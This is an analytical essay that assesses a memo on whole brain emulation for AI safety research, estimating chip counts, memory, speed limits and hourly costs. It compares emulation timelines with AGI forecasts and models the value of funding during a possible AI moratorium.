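The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and synapses account for 98% of it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform 6.7 × 10¹³ general-purpose operations per second, so dividing the total by that rate gives about 209,000 chips.

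The H100 has circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, and they are much faster than its general-purpose circuits. A brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for an emulation to use them. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that xAI's Colossus, a cluster that had 100,000 H100s at the time, could run a human emulation because its theoretical peak is above 10²⁰ operations per second. But that peak assumes dense multiplication. On its general-purpose circuits, the cluster would reach 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about half of what the brain model needs.

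Moving the data is even harder than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and the program reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to move 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take nine million chips. Careful programming could reduce the number to between 400,000 and a million, according to the memo.

### From 200,000 chips to 20,000

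Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so at almost every step nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the previous spike at once. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second the program does that many per synapse each second instead of 80,000.

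The memo predicts that the whole simulation would run 10 to 50 times faster. The gain is smaller than 800 times because the neurons' voltages still change continuously and the chips have to send each other spikes. Storing most numbers at half precision would roughly double the chips' speed again. With plasticity added, which doubles the original workload, the memo estimates that the arithmetic would then need only about 5,000 chips. That estimate seems to count the gain from half precision twice, and 10,000 is closer.

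Memory now sets the number of chips, because a computer has to store every synapse, even idle ones. The memo's main text gives a range of 3–5 petabytes of memory and 10,000–40,000 H100s, but an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3–5 petabytes would fill 37,500–62,500 of them. According to the appendix, the lower chip counts assume that programmers delete the brain's weakest synapses.

| Assumption | Memory needed | H100s by division | The memo's figure |
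|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all synapses, with learning variables at full precision | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 | Not among its cases |
| Keep all synapses, with more compression | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 40,000 |
| Delete a moderate number | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Delete most of them | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 |

Nobody has tested such deletion on a biologically detailed model of a brain, and it is a risky way to save memory in an emulation that has to learn, because learning might later strengthen a synapse that is weak now. A team that wanted an accurate copy of a person should therefore plan for about 50,000 H100s. The memo's central estimate of 20,000 is optimistic, and so are the cost estimates based on it.

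The number could also be much higher. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which event-driven programming couldn't reduce much. That would take about 230,000 H100s even at half precision.

### Why emulations would run near human speed

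The plans for using emulated safety researchers assume that the emulations could think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. Conventional chips probably can't run them that fast, because each step of the simulation depends on the one before. The cluster has 100 microseconds to complete a step at human speed, and 100/*N* microseconds at *N* times human speed.

If the emulation runs on 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step to update them. At five times human speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for handling synapses and exchanging spikes. At ten times human speed, each step must finish in ten microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

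Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic, but it would also raise the cost, and messages would still take time to travel. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as one round trip across a fast computer network. At 1,000 times, it lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. The brain's own delays could ease the communication problem. A spike can take several milliseconds to reach a distant region, so chips that model regions far apart don't have to exchange messages at every step, though they would still have to do as much arithmetic.

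Better hardware will help less than the history of computing suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold in the same period. At those rates, processing speed would increase 243-fold in ten years and link capacity about fivefold.

### What an hour of thought would cost

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much. Renting 50,000 chips would cost $100,000 an hour.

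Owning the hardware might be cheaper than renting it. The El Capitan supercomputer has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the whole model without deleting synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer at $600 million, or about $13,700 an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity and staff. The rental figure is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, though a large project might pay less.

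The comparison with AI is much worse for emulation. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, which cost between three and nine cents at the prices of leading language models. An emulation might need several hours to write it and, by one estimate, would cost around a million times as much. This estimate favors AI, because an AI agent may read and reason through far more text than it finally writes. But even with 100 times as many tokens, the AI would cost under $10, compared with over $100,000 for three hours of emulation. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading model at once, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips each.

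Getting Salamon's 4,000 years of thinking from a four-year lead would take 200 emulations running at five times human speed. At the costs above, that would require four million H100s and about $280 billion. Each emulation would experience at most 20 of those years, so the team would be comparable to a medium-sized research institute rather than a single mind that could work on a problem for thousands of years.

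Hardware would also limit the number of emulations. The memo uses the *AI 2027* scenario's forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of those chips could run 50 emulations.

### The largest simulations so far

No one has run a model close to this detailed at human scale. In 2021, Japanese researchers simulated the 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a whole human brain, on 14,012 graphics chips. According to Schons, the computer took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, so it ran about 120 times slower than real time.

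The Fudan model was much simpler than the one in the memo. It used point neurons with about 600 synapses each, while the true average is around 2,000. The team estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of the lead researcher, Jianfeng Feng, but such scans can't show single cells. They then converted the model's spikes into a predicted brain scan and found a moderate correlation with his real scans. The simulation was an achievement in computing, but it provides little evidence that the model worked like Feng's brain.

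Simulating one hour of activity at that pace would take about 1.7 million chip-hours. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chip-hours, 84 times fewer, for a far more detailed model. H100s are more powerful than the Fudan team's chips, which had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, and event-driven software could reduce the chip-hours much further. But nobody has shown these savings on a network that fills thousands of chips. Schons is less optimistic. He thinks even the simplest human-scale model would need 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time moving data.

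### Whether emulations could get cheaper

One reply is that a lot of the detail in a brain doesn't affect how it thinks. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's abilities would take around 10¹⁵ operations per second, which about 15 H100s could supply for $30 an hour. An emulation at that price would cost less than a human professional. However, his estimate is for matching a brain's abilities, which a system could do without being a copy of anyone.

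Using simpler neuron models wouldn't be enough to reach that price, because synapses take up most of the memory. Even at four bytes per synapse, barely enough to record which neuron it leads to, 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of 8,500 H100s.

Developers could save more by distillation, which means training a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation. According to the memo, this would probably work for a few seconds of behaviour. To learn how a person's beliefs change over a year, though, the network might need examples that cover a year. Running the emulation for one subjective year at five times human speed would cost $70 million, and might mean putting a conscious person through that year just to produce training data. The network would also be only a simulation of the person, which removes much of the reason for preferring it to ordinary AI.

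Special hardware is a better way to keep the emulation intact. Some chips are built for networks of spiking neurons that update only when a spike arrives. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but matching its synapses would take more than 1,300. The chips also work best with simple neurons, because detailed ones change continuously and are harder to update this way.

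Ordinary chips will get cheaper too. Between 2004 and 2024, the memory of leading supercomputers grew 540-fold, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. If the cost of running an emulation halved that often, $40,000 an hour would fall to about $75 in 20 years. The two sceptical arguments therefore partly conflict. An emulation built soon after an early AGI would be extremely expensive, but one that arrived in the late 2040s might cost less per hour than a human professional.

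An emulation would still have to compete with AI running on the same cheaper hardware. The memo argues that human brains are unlikely to win, because much of their capacity goes to running a body and they can use only learning rules that chemistry allows. An emulation would inherit these limits, while AI developers can replace any part of their systems that works badly.

### Emulation dates and AGI dates

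Schons gives the most detailed recent forecasts for emulation. His optimistic dates assume generous funding and no major setbacks, and he would expect a mouse only after success with a smaller animal:

| Brain | Optimistic date | More conservative date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | 2028–2033 | Not given | $100 million |
| Mouse | Mid-2030s | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | $1 billion |
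| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s | Tens of billions of dollars |

He adds that the mouse and human costs could easily be ten times higher. Sandberg's 2064 median falls between the two human dates.

The first row is the easiest to check, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for the fly and the fish. Schons's $100 million budget includes $75 million to record and map 50 animals and $10 million for a virtual body, but only question marks for the growth and pruning of connections and for neuromodulation. The project might therefore produce an accurate fly emulation on time, but one that can't learn, and the cost of one that can would still be unknown.

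His mouse date also looks early. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a complete map of a mouse's wiring to take another 10 to 15 years, so the map would be finished around or after Schons's optimistic date for a working model. His human date may also be for something less than a copied person. The memo's author reads it as the date for a frozen emulation of a generic human brain, although Schons lists plasticity as a requirement.

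Forecasts for AGI vary almost as widely. As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a stricter definition, under which AI must beat at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, in 2047.

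AGI arrives at least 15 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation under the faster forecast, and at about the same time under the slower ones. The memo's claim that there is "essentially no overlap" is therefore too strong, but emulation comes first only if AGI is late and nearly everything in emulation goes well.

Today's AI agents make the slow case harder to believe, though they don't refute it. METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Agents still have difficulty with research that requires judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the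 researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. No animal emulation can yet do either kind of work.

### From AGI to the first emulation

AGI could speed up emulation a great deal. It could trace neurons almost for free, design better experiments and write better simulation software. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across dozens of steps that have to happen in order, many of them limited by chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the physical work would take even with superintelligent help:

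| Step | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches |
| Emulate a mouse and check it | 2–4 | Each failed attempt adds weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 | Tissue has to absorb chemicals, and thousands of microscopes have to image it |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives six months as a very optimistic total and more than a year as a more realistic one, but its opening summary suggests several years.

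Several years seems more likely. The memo's figures imply that a three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable ones a year. Tests of learning are also hard to speed up, because comparing an emulated mouse with a living one over six months of learning takes six months.

A superintelligent AI might replace some laboratory work by simulating the molecules in a synapse, but this is far too slow at present. In the memo's example, simulating part of the chemistry of one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, took 2,400 processor-core-hours for ten seconds of biological time. Simulating an hour would take 864,000 core-hours, and learning involves many more molecules than the simulation included. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the computation, but researchers would still need living neurons to check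 the results.

If AGI can do so much of the work, money spent beforehand would bring the first emulation forward only slightly. The memo's rough guess is that everyone's research over the five years before AGI might bring it forward by one month in total. A $100 million project would account for about nine days of that.

### A race against the end of a moratorium

If nobody slows AI down, even a one-year gap between AGI and emulation would probably be too long, because AI would keep improving while brains were still being scanned. According to the memo, emulation therefore matters mainly if governments recognise the danger and agree on a worldwide moratorium on more capable AI. Emulations could then be built and put to work before development resumed.

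Arriving nine days earlier would help only if the moratorium collapsed during those nine days. Suppose it has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulation takes *T* months. The chance that it lasts until emulation is nearly ready is about e^(−hT), and the chance that it collapses within a short period of Δ months after that is about hΔ. Multiplying them gives:

value = hΔ × e^(−hT)

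This is greatest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts, on average, exactly as long as emulation takes to build. The formula then becomes:

value = Δ/(eT)

Here e is about 2.718. With Δ = 0.3 months and T = 12 months, the value is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. It falls if the moratorium is either weaker or stronger:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that nine days make the difference |
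|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 0.1% |

Extra funding would rarely determine whether emulation is ready before a moratorium ends, because a weak moratorium usually collapses too early even with the funding, and a strong one lasts long enough without it. The memo uses 0.3% as a typical chance that $100 million would make the difference. It then assumes a 1% chance that the world agrees on a moratorium and that emulations are useful in it, and that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The resulting reduction in risk is 0.3% × 1% × 10%, or three in a million.

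All three numbers are guesses, and the formula omits the time emulations would need to do useful work before the moratorium ends. If that work takes another 12 months, T becomes 24 and the best possible value halves to under 0.5%. But a project that removed a bottleneck could save far more than nine days. If it saved three months, the best case would be about 9%.

Political interest in slowing AI has grown in 2026, which might raise the 1%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks, which is far short of a worldwide halt of a year or more. But the Associated Press reported the same month, in *Trump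 vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that the US president opposed holding the industry back.

The moratorium would also have to start at the right moment. If it stopped AI before AI could do most of the neuroscience, emulation would take decades instead of a year, and the moratorium might have to last until the late 2040s or beyond. If it started later, existing AI might already be dangerous enough to make the moratorium useless. The plan works best between these points, when AI can speed up biology but people can still control it. Nobody knows how long that period would last or whether it would exist.

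### What would reverse the conclusion

The order of arrival could change if AI progress stalled for a decade while emulation kept to Schons's optimistic schedule. The earliest sign that emulation was on schedule would be a fly or fish model that learns as the animal does, finished by about 2033 and near its budget. A model that couldn't learn would be much weaker evidence, because nobody has managed to estimate the cost of emulating learning.

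More funding could also change when emulation arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues put total spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions. The memo accepts that funding on that scale would bring emulation forward considerably, but doesn't expect anyone to provide it before AGI. Such funding would also increase the danger that a half-finished project would help AI developers before it produced an emulation.

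A durable international ban on more capable AI would improve emulation's prospects the most. It would give researchers time to test their work on mice and monkeys, and hardware time to get cheaper. Emulations would then compete only with human researchers and whatever AI the ban allowed, rather than with AI that kept improving. But a ban that lasted for decades would also give human researchers decades to work on AI safety, so supporters would still have to show that emulations could do something that people with more time could not.
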